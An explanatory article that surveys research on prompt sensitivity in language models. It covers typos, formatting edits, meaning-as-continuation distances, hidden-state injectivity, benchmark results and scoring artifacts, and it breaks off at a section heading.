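# Whether a Language Model Reads the Same Meaning When a Text's Surface Form Changes

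## What it means for a model to read two texts as the same

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a text, the prompt, and calculates which text is likely to follow it. People can put the same request to a model in many slightly different forms. Researchers call an edit a surface change if it alters the form of a text, such as a typo, a space, a separator, a tone or a number format, but leaves the task and its correct answer unchanged. Prompt sensitivity is how far a model's output changes when the prompt undergoes such an edit. Here is one question in five versions:

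- How many eggs are in 12 boxes of 6?
- How many egsg are in 12 boxes of 6?
- How many eggs are in 12 boxes of 6...
- How many eggs are in 12 boxes of 6, you useless machine?
- How many eggs are in twelve boxes of 6?

The answer is 72 every time, and few readers would hesitate over any of the five versions. The model, though, works on tokens rather than letters or meanings. Software first cuts the text into these tokens, chunks of characters that may be whole words or fragments, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. "Eggs" and "egsg" become different tokens, as do "12" and "twelve", so the model receives five different sequences. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 kinds of edit, nearly all of which change the token sequence without changing how a person reads the text. An extreme case is the zero-width space, an invisible character that splits a word into extra tokens.

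The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that stands for that token in its context. The hidden state of the last token at the last layer acts as a summary of the whole prompt, and the model computes from it the next-token distribution, the probabilities of every possible next token. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) writes the step as

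$$o = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $W$ is a table of learned numbers with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If a typo shifts the state by a small amount $\Delta h$, the distribution becomes $\mathrm{softmax}(W(h+\Delta h))$. Every probability may move a little without changing which token comes out on top. If two tokens were nearly level, a tiny shift is enough to swap them. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

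The text that follows the egg question also depends on the kind of model. A base model, trained only to continue text, might add a second exam question, because questions often come in lists. An instruction-tuned model, which is a base model trained further to answer requests, will normally reply with a number.

### Three tests of sameness

The easiest test counts two prompts as the same if the model gives the same answer to both. For free-text answers, the test needs a rule for when two answers match, since "72" and "seventy-two eggs" can mean the same thing but are different strings. *Propaganda AI* (2025) counts two replies as equivalent when each entails the other, and uses another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge both entailments.

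A stricter test requires the model to give every possible continuation, not only the final answer, the same probability after both prompts. The strictest test requires the model's hidden state to be the same at the end of both prompts.

The answer, continuation and hidden-state tests can give different results for the same prompts. *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a school problem in which a woman borrows 1000 dollars at 5% interest a month, compounded monthly, and the model must find the least whole number of months after which she owes more than twice what she borrowed. One edited version changes "borrows" to "takes a loan of" and "least" to "smallest". Another adds "During a budgeting exercise" at the start. The final answer, 15, stays correct, but the probabilities of individual tokens in the worked solution change substantially. The prompts therefore pass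 the answer test but fail the continuation test. They also fail the hidden-state test, because different token sequences almost never produce the same state, for reasons given below.

The size of a change in a model's hidden state is a poor guide to its effect on the answer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026), whose experiments include Qwen models, points out that two rewrites can both move the hidden state a long way while only one changes the answer. The outcome depends partly on how far the model originally scored the right option above the runner-up. When that margin is wide, the answer can stay the same after a shift that would have changed it had the margin been narrow.

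Whether a model reads two texts as the same depends on the test used. A company that only needs correct invoices may care about just the model's answers, but someone who wants to know what the model computed has to look beyond them.

### Meaning as the set of things that could come next

The continuation test comes with a definition of meaning. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, proposed that what a text means to a model is the way the model would continue it. They give each possible continuation $t$ of a prompt $s$, made up of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the score

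$$M_s(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid s\,a_1 \dots a_{i-1})^{1/m}$$

which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of its tokens. It is also the inverse of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. The root $1/m$ keeps long continuations from scoring low merely because they are long. The meaning of $s$ is then the whole function $M_s$, with a score for every continuation there could be. Two texts $u$ and $v$ are equivalent for the model if $M_u = M_v$, that is, if no continuation tells them apart.

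An earlier version of this idea comes from automata theory, the mathematics of simple machines that read symbols one at a time. For example, if every opening bracket needs a closing one, exactly the same endings complete the beginnings "(" and "()(", so a machine that checks brackets can treat them as one state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) applies this to language models by checking whether a model treats sequences that lead to the same state alike, and whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states. Both checks are needed because a model that ignored its input would be unaffected by typos but would also fail to distinguish texts with different meanings.

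Neither a strict nor a loose reading of the definition works for real models. A real model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, to many decimal places, and an extra space will probably change some of them. If prompts had to produce identical probabilities to mean the same thing, nearly every prompt would have its own meaning. A looser reading compares only which continuations the model allows, as with the brackets. But *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* notes that in practice these models give every sequence some nonzero probability. Under the looser reading, all prompts would therefore mean the same thing.

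That leaves a distance, a number for how different two prompts are. Liu and colleagues use

$$d(u,v) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\bigl|\log M_u(t) - \log M_v(t)\bigr|$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over continuations, half of them sampled after $u$ and half after $v$. In their main experiments they let the model write 20 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, scored all 40 after both prompts, and averaged the absolute differences. A continuation that scores 0.5 after one prompt and 0.25 after the other contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69. One that scores the same after both contributes nothing.

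Comparing only the next token takes less computation but throws away most of the information, because "the" is a likely next word after all sorts of sentences. Liu and colleagues tested both approaches against seven sets of human ratings of how similar pairs of sentences are. For Falcon-7B, a base model from 2023, the rank correlation with the human ratings (scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement) averaged 22.4 for the next-token comparison and 65.7 for whole continuations. With whole continuations, the small GPT-2 reached 49.3 and LLaMA-33B 66.6. Instruction tuning made little difference, with LLaMA-13B scoring 65.3 and its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna-13B, scoring 65.1. So the distance tracks something that people recognise as meaning, at least in models of that generation, though far from perfectly.

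The distance between two texts also depends on their form. Liu and colleagues give the example of "The dog ate the bone" with and without its full stop. The next word probably starts with a capital letter only if the full stop is there, so the distance between the two versions is likely to be larger than a person would judge it to be. When they added missing full stops before comparing sentences, the average correlation rose from 41.8 to 49.3 for GPT-2 and from 58.9 to 65.3 for LLaMA-13B.

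A model that expects different continuations for two texts has not necessarily misread either one. An unpunctuated sentence might go on ("in the garden"), and a rude question is more likely than a polite one to come from a heated conversation. A careful human reader would expect different continuations too. Failing the continuation test shows that the model registered the surface change, but not whether it misunderstood the text.

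Other distances serve the same purpose. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, to search for unintelligible prompts that act like ordinary ones. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) compares log probabilities across prompt templates, the fixed wording and layout into which each question of a test goes. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) turns a distance between two prompts into a score for one question $x$, by averaging over a collection of edited versions $x'$:

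$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[D\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's output distribution for the prompt $x$, and $D$ is the chosen measure of difference. The result depends on both the model and the edits in the collection.

### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for the models in common use, different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last token. A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. The theorem makes it almost impossible for a model to correct a typo somewhere in its layers and arrive at exactly the state it would have reached without it.

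The theorem has several conditions. The model must be a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for text generators, in which each token draws only on itself and the tokens before it. It needs at least one attention head per layer (attention is the mechanism that carries information between tokens). Its vocabulary and its maximum prompt length must be finite. Its components must be real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that holds for the exponential function and for common activation functions such as GELU. Training must start from random parameters drawn from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and run for a finite number $T$ of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one over the random start,

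$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

where $r(s;\theta_T)$ is the final hidden state at the last token of prompt $s$ and $\theta_T$ stands for the trained parameters.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different hidden states, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly initialized parameters therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same hidden state, and since there are only finitely many prompts, this holds for all pairs at once. Training preserves this result because a gradient step does not turn a region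 of parameter space with volume into a set without any.

Exceptions to the theorem have to be built deliberately. For example, swapping two tokens changes nothing if they have exactly the same starting vector. The theorem also applies to token sequences, so if software normalises away a character difference before splitting the text into tokens, the model receives the same tokens for both versions.

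The theorem's guarantee applies to an idealised model with infinitely precise numbers, but a model running on a chip has to round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) stresses this limit and measures how much room there is for rounding. If the closest two states in a set of prompts are a distance $m$ apart, they stay distinct as long as rounding moves each by less than $m/2$. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions (different prompts with the same state) at full precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits, but found a small number after rounding to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama-3.1-8B, and also found no collisions. Those are a small fraction of the possible pairs (Gemma 3-1B has over 34 billion pairs of single-token prompts alone),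 so the searches support the theorem but don't settle whether it holds on computers with finite precision.

The hidden state therefore still contains the typo. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from the hidden states at one layer, and on GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error. But the theorem sets no minimum distance between two states, and it doesn't establish whether the difference affects the answer. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, describe hidden states as carrying wording, syntax, style and content all at once, so we should expect some distance between a clean question and a misspelled one. Raw distance also isn't a reliable measure of difference in meaning. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that rewrites with the same meaning sometimes shift a model's internal geometry more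 than edits that change it. Since two versions won't have identical hidden states, researchers can instead measure how far apart the states are, in which respects, and how the difference affects the output.

### The human side of the comparison

All of this assumes that a person would call the two texts the same, so studies also need a rule for deciding that. Most take the same practical approach as Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) in *Brittlebench*, who accept an edit if it leaves the expected correct answer unchanged and removes nothing a reader needs to find that answer. They acknowledge that a model may split the two versions into completely different tokens, but argue that this doesn't matter to users, who expect the same output either way.

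They also checked their edits by having three experts label samples of the riskiest kinds (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words) and having GPT-5 judge 2,400 examples. Only five of those 2,400 had lost something crucial, in each case because the edit affected a word that the question's logic depended on. A split in "greater than" can change a comparison, and a missing "of" or "to" can make it unclear how two quantities relate.

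Tran instead had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether two texts mean the same. It labeled the meaning as unchanged for every formatting edit but for only 74% of word-level edits. This does not conflict with the earlier figure, because Tran used only six source texts and included harsher word-level edits, such as replacing "their" with "there". Still, the two results suggest that keeping the answer the same is an easier standard to meet than keeping the meaning the same.

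The answer-based rule doesn't cover the many requests that have no single correct answer. For example, a ruder request for a letter of apology might reasonably get a different letter. Some studies therefore use other rules. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) requires edits to preserve truth-conditional meaning, roughly the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* requires an edit to leave the probabilities of the possible interpretations nearly unchanged. That rule works better for ambiguous questions, but those probabilities must first be estimated.

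The size of an edit does not show whether the meaning has changed. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) notes that a long paraphrase can keep a meaning that a single negation reverses. Adding commas can also change the meaning. "Ana's brothers who live in Leeds are doctors" allows for other brothers elsewhere, while "Ana's brothers, who live in Leeds, are doctors" implies that all of them live in Leeds. Dropping an apostrophe, one of the most common typos in Tran's catalogue, can turn "it's" into "its", a different word.

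Changing capital letters can alter meaning just as easily. "What is the density of mercury?" is about a metal, at roughly 13.5 grams per cubic centimetre, and "What is the density of Mercury?" is about a planet, at roughly 5.4. Tran's catalogue also includes an edit that capitalises every word, which would make these two questions identical. A benchmark with the metal's density as its correct answer would then mark the planet's density as an error, even though the edited question could be about either.

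## How stability is measured, and what the scoring adds

Most tests of prompt sensitivity start from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers edit the questions or the surrounding text, run a model on each version and compare the scores. Studies that use this method have reached very different conclusions. They summarise the results in different ways, and the scoring can be wrong when a model changes the form of its reply.

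### Ways to count a change

Suppose a benchmark has only two questions, and a model answers each of them in four versions:

| | Original | Typo | Extra spaces | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | right | right | right | right |
| Question B | right | wrong | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The accuracy drop is the score on the original minus the score on an edited version. Here it is 50 points for the typo and zero for the paraphrase. The best-to-worst range is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, also 50 points here. FormatSpread, a tool that tries many layouts of one prompt, reports this range. The standard deviation, or how far the four scores typically lie from their average, is 25 points. A drop or range based on the worst version tends to grow as researchers try more versions, because each one is another chance of a low score.

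These figures all compare averages over questions, so they don't show changes that cancel out. For example, if the typo made the model fail only question B and the paraphrase made it fail only question A, both versions would score 50%.

Someone choosing between models may care more about how they rank than about their scores. To check whether an edit changes the ranking, researchers rank the models on the original and edited questions and compute Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses. With six models, one swap between neighbours lowers it to 0.94. An edit can reorder closely matched models while hardly changing their scores, whereas one that lowers every model's score by ten points leaves the ranking unchanged.

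All these measures need only the model's replies. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, instead compare how combinations of input words contribute to the model's output score.

### Splitting the variance

Some questions are hard however people word them, while others come out right in one wording and wrong in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two in Brittlebench with a standard result from statistics, the law of total variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, had used the same law to separate the effect of the choice of questions from the randomness of a model's answers. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the version of the prompt. Then

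$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\bigr]$$

The first term on the right is the variance between questions, which Romanou and colleagues call item difficulty. The second is the average variance within a question as its wording changes, which they attribute to prompt sensitivity.

In the example above, the model gets question A right 4 times out of 4 and question B right 2 times out of 4. Its overall accuracy is 6/8 = 0.75, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The averages for the two questions are 1 and 0.5, each 0.25 away from the overall average, so the variance between questions is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance within question A is 0 and within question B is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.125. The two parts add up to 0.1875, and the within-question part, which is due to prompt sensitivity, makes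 up two thirds of the total. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score.

A share can change even when the model's behaviour does not. If we add a question C that the model gets wrong in all four versions, the total variance rises to 0.25 and the prompt part falls to about 0.083, because it is now averaged over three questions. The brittleness score drops from two thirds to one third, although the model answers A and B exactly as before. The score therefore depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, as well as on the edits. Romanou and colleagues note that harsher edits would raise all their scores, so they recommend comparing models only within their own set.

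The split also assumes that a changed result comes from the changed wording. But suppose the model has an even chance of getting question B right on any attempt, whatever the wording. Then 2 out of 4 is the most likely outcome, with a probability of 37.5%, and the formula would still assign all of that variance to the prompt. Researchers have to run the same version several times to separate chance from the effect of wording. Brittlebench has one run per version, so Romanou and colleagues describe their prompt component as an upper bound.

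The randomness can be large. Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the noise from answering the same question again usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, found that the relative influence of prompts and repeated sampling from the same model depends on what researchers measure. Prompts explained 36% of the variance in the output's originality and repeated sampling 11%, but for its quantity, prompts explained only 4% and repeated sampling 34%. With a single sample per prompt, someone studying quantity could easily mistake chance for an effect of wording.

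### Brittlebench's results

Brittlebench covers 15 edits in four groups. Word-level edits add typos or spaces, delete function words, or merge and split words. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Augmentation adds text such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrasing rewords the question. Romanou and colleagues applied each edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks in general knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. They tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families.

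The table gives the accuracy drop, in percentage points, for the most damaging edit in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
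| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level edits lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, and the larger models did only a little better than the small ones. Paraphrases had little effect except on GPT-5, and both Llama 3.1 models scored slightly higher on them than on the originals. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made some questions easier by standardising their language. The effects of padding varied most. Quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 16.5 points and spaces did not change it, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 1.5 points from spaces and 1.0 from line breaks.

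Each entry overstates the effect of a typical edit because it is the worst case within its group. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 6.5-point drop came from runs of extra spaces. Typos lowered its score by 4.3 points and spaces around punctuation by only 0.2. The average drop over all six word-level edits was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The gap between the two models is also uncertain. Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks and got 95% intervals of 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude's word-level drop and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5's.

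The edits were also heavy, with each word having a 50% chance of being selected for typos in the default setting, a much higher rate than in most messages people send. When Romanou and colleagues added more typos, the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B fell more or less steadily. The word-level figures are therefore best read as results for very messy text.

A single edit changed the order of the six downloadable models in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between two neighbours. The rank correlations better show the size of the changes. They averaged 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, where the order stayed nearly the same, but 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Without repeated runs, nobody can say how many of the smaller swaps would have happened with no edit.

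By the variance split, prompt sensitivity accounted for about half of the variance in most of the downloadable models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Among benchmarks, it accounted for over half on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that once most models know the material, the remaining differences between them come from how well they handle messy prompts. For GPQA, uncertainty is at least as plausible an explanation, since a model that is unsure of a hard question may change its guess for almost any reason.

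The edits had a different effect on code. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the damaged words into their programs, so that a variable called "number", for example, became "numbe r", and the program failed its tests even where the logic was sound. A person would call this a poor way to handle a typo, but it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the task.

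### Whether reasoning helps

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning because of the cost. Its accuracy on the unedited questions was 74%, below Qwen3-32B's 82%, so its row in the table is weak evidence of how GPT-5 performs at its best. A model that reasons for longer might notice a typo and work out the intended word.

Romanou and colleagues tested this idea on Claude Opus 4.5 with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They added typos and extra spaces to the questions and deleted function words. These edits lowered scores by 2.79 points without written reasoning and 2.38 with it, a difference of just 0.41 points. A second model, GPT-5, graded the written reasoning and gave slightly lower marks when the question contained errors, which suggests that the edits affected the reasoning too.

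Both drops are smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points Claude lost with the same edits in the main results, possibly because this analysis left out every question where the software couldn't find an answer in the model's reply. The larger benchmarks may also have carried more weight. Claude's accuracy on the unedited questions was 92% here and 79% in the main results, so the two sets of figures don't measure quite the same thing.

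A newer comparison found a larger loss of accuracy with reasoning than without it. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and with it set to high, on four benchmarks of 100 questions each. They replaced one letter with a neighbouring key in 10% of the words, a much lighter change than Brittlebench's. Accuracy fell by 9.3 points without reasoning and by 14.7 points with it, from about 91% in both cases. Zhu and colleagues think that long reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. With so few questions, the result is weak evidence that reasoning increases the loss, but it does not support the idea that GPT-5's minimal reasoning setting explains its losses.

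Surface changes may matter less on difficult mathematics. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, worked with a competition that labels each pair of model and problem as robust or fragile. The organisers take problems that a model always solves, measure its accuracy on several kinds of rewrite and keep the largest drop. They label the pair robust if that drop is at most 10 points and fragile if it is 25 points or more. Across eight systems, including gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, surface rewrites caused the largest drop in 10% of cases or fewer. The most common cause, at 43%, was an added premise that contradicted the problem, which changes its meaning. These percentages come from only seven olympiad problems, so they are weak evidence at best.

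### When the marking creates the drop

Each of these tests needs a way to decide whether a reply is correct. For multiple-choice questions, Brittlebench's software extracts the letter the model puts inside an answer tag. If a model gives the right answer without the tag, the software can't detect it.

This seems to have happened in some of Brittlebench's results. With a few solved examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 33% on the unedited questions and 11% after quotation marks were added at both ends. Most of these benchmarks offer four or five options, so random guessing would score about 20 to 25%. A score of 11% probably means many replies contained no readable answer.

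Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier research came from marking of this kind. They tested four small downloadable models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The models answered questions from six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions, the option labels and the requested form of the answer, but not the questions. Only four of the seven models answered one of the benchmarks, because its stories were too long for the others.

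Hua and colleagues then marked the same tasks in two ways. The first used traditional rules. For multiple-choice questions, the rule treats the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without using a written reply. This can fail with one template, which asks the model to answer with a sentence beginning "I have chosen option". The likely next token is then "I", and the probabilities of "A" or "B" at that point may be a poor guide to which option the model would go on to name. For free-text questions about stories, the rule counts shared words, so "Fifty years" gets half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

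The second way of scoring used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as a judge. It received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under the traditional rule ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90% and the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The rank correlation between templates for the four downloadable models rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

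When Hua and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, the standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02, so newer models are not the whole explanation. Stable rankings don't always require a language model as a judge. For the MATH benchmark, software that recognises equivalent formulas produced rankings almost as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.959 and 0.965.

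Later tests have found the same problem in other settings. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that the original software failed to read 19.5% of replies when the prompt contained no solved examples and 76% when it contained five. These failures lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the real decline in its answers was about 0.27. With the faulty software, the model that was strongest without examples would have come last.

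*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a case in which the scoring software produced the entire measured effect. The software marked 154 of 400 replies as correct when the model received no hint, and none when it received a misleading one. Every reply marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the model had been instructed to include. Once the researchers deleted the marker, the software marked all 800 replies as correct. The hint had changed how often the model cited its source, and the software had scored that change as a 38.5-point drop in accuracy.

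Stronger models also make format errors. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a competition on linguistics puzzles, extracting the answers more carefully raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0. Scores did not change for runs whose format was already clean.

### Why both results can be true

Hua and colleagues conclude that models are more stable than people had believed, and Romanou and colleagues conclude that even leading models remain fragile. The two groups mostly tested different things. Hua and colleagues changed the text around the question, while Brittlebench's most consistent losses come from typos, deletions and spacing changes inside it. The two largely agree on rewording, where their tests overlap most. Without solved examples in the prompt, no model in Brittlebench except GPT-5 lost more than 1.2 points to paraphrasing. With solved examples,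 the losses were sometimes larger, reaching 3.2 points for Qwen3-8B and about 4 for Llama-3.1-70B.

The argument about marking applies most strongly to padding, which leaves the question's words intact, lowers small models' scores far more than commercial models' scores, and produces scores below the level of guessing. A judge might well recover a large part of those losses. It would probably recover less of the losses from typos, because a typo in the question is unlikely to make the model drop the answer tag. This remains an inference until someone re-marks Brittlebench's replies with a judge.

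Hua and colleagues' data also contain more instability than their averages show. Three students marked replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using one model per benchmark. Only 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 templates or incorrectly under all 12. The figure was 86% for ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average accuracy hardly moved, and 52% for GPQA. The averages varied less because changes from right to wrong largely cancelled out changes from wrong to right.

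Twelve identical results in a row is a demanding standard. If every reply had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from the usual result for its question, only about 73% of questions would pass. The figure is therefore compatible with a model whose results rarely change, and Hua and colleagues present it as evidence of stability. That is a fair reading for a company comparing two models on thousands of questions, because errors can cancel out across a benchmark, but this doesn't help a person who asks one question once.

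Better scoring did not make every ranking stable. On GPQA, using the judge raised the rank correlation for the four downloadable models from 0.15 to only 0.50. Those models may perform too similarly on such hard questions for any set of 12 templates to rank them consistently.

### Judges have prompt sensitivity too

A judge is itself a language model, so its verdicts may depend on how researchers word its instructions. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured this for 25 judges from eight developers on 880 items. The four tasks were deciding whether a statement is true, rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, choosing the more relevant of two passages, and choosing the better of two replies. Each item came with two wordings of the same instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?"

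To keep randomness apart from wording, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each judge the same instruction twice and the reworded one twice. They then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across wordings:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS} = \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{para}} - \mathrm{JSS}_{\text{rep}}$$

The Judge Sensitivity Score (JSS) is the share of items that receive the same verdict when judged twice. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave 99.8% of summaries the same coherence rating when the instruction stayed the same and 79.2% when it changed. Brittlebench lacks a repeated run with the same instruction.

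Averaged over judges, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing between replies and 3.4 for relevance. Some loss was almost certain, so Bellibatlu and colleagues tested whether it exceeded 2 points, allowing for the tendency of models from the same developer to behave alike. The test supported a loss of more than 2 points only for coherence and factual accuracy.

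Much of the loss for coherence comes from the rating scale. A judge choosing among five ratings can easily move from a 3 to a 4. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points.

The subtraction can make an inconsistent judge look insensitive to wording, because a judge that often gives different answers to identical prompts has little agreement left to lose. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeated its coherence rating only 67% of the time, and its apparent loss from rewording was just 5.4 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where a judge's self-agreement was below 90%. The remaining evidence includes no OpenAI model, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgement. An earlier version, which the researchers withdrew, contained an instruction that reversed the meaning of the answers.

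In another test, changing only the labels had a large effect. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a judge at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. Even so, two identical repeats matched the original verdicts on outcomes 96.7% and 93.3% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the repeats scored 0.95 and 0.91. Rewording the instruction lowered the score to 0.68. Replacing the category names with neutral codes such as "L1", while keeping their definitions word for word, lowered it to 0.57. The judge had evidently relied on the names as well as the definitions. Human annotators can also shift with the wording of their instructions, so the instructions themselves may account for some of the change.

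None of this overturns Hua and colleagues' result, because their judge had the easier task of comparing a reply with a supplied correct answer, which JudgeSense does not test. On ARC-Challenge, replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed nearly all the averages by less than a point. Agreement between the judge and the students, on the same scale from chance to perfect, was 0.92 overall. It was only 0.67 for the questions about stories, where the students also agreed less with one another.

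The choice of judge still affected the measured stability. For Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation across templates was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini marked them and 0.020 when Gemini marked them itself. The tested model was the same in both cases, so most of the larger figure probably came from the judge.

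## Typos, from letters to tokens to repair

In Brittlebench, word-level edits, including typos, lowered every model's score by 6 to 10 points, but the stronger models still answered most of the edited questions correctly. They did so even though one misplaced letter can replace a word's usual token with several unrelated ones.

### How one token becomes several

Most language models split text into tokens with byte-pair encoding. As Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Broken Tokens?*, the software first learns a list of merges from a large collection of text. It starts from single bytes (in English, one byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark), joins the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. To split a new text, it starts from single bytes again and applies the same merges in the same order.

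Take a tiny training text in which "eggs" occurs five times, "leg" four times and "bags" three times. The most frequent pair is e+g, with nine occurrences, so the first merge creates "eg". The pair g+s, with eight, comes next and creates "gs". The third merge joins "eg" and "gs" into "eggs". Here is what those three merges do to the correct word and to a version with its last two letters swapped:

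| Step | eggs | egsg |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters | e · g · g · s | e · g · s · g |
| Merge e+g | eg · g · s | eg · s · g |
| Merge g+s | eg · gs | eg · s · g |
| Merge eg+gs | eggs | eg · s · g |

In "egsg" the second merge doesn't apply, because the only g before an s is already part of "eg". The third merge doesn't apply either, so the typo turns one token into three. Real training text would contain the token "eggs" many times, in sentences about breakfast and hens, but would hardly ever contain "eg", "s" and "g" in a row.

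Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of merges, so the pieces are often longer than this and can resemble unrelated words. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young" with a stray e, "youneg", which the tokenizer splits into "you" and "neg". Neither piece relates to age.

### Why a space at the end can matter

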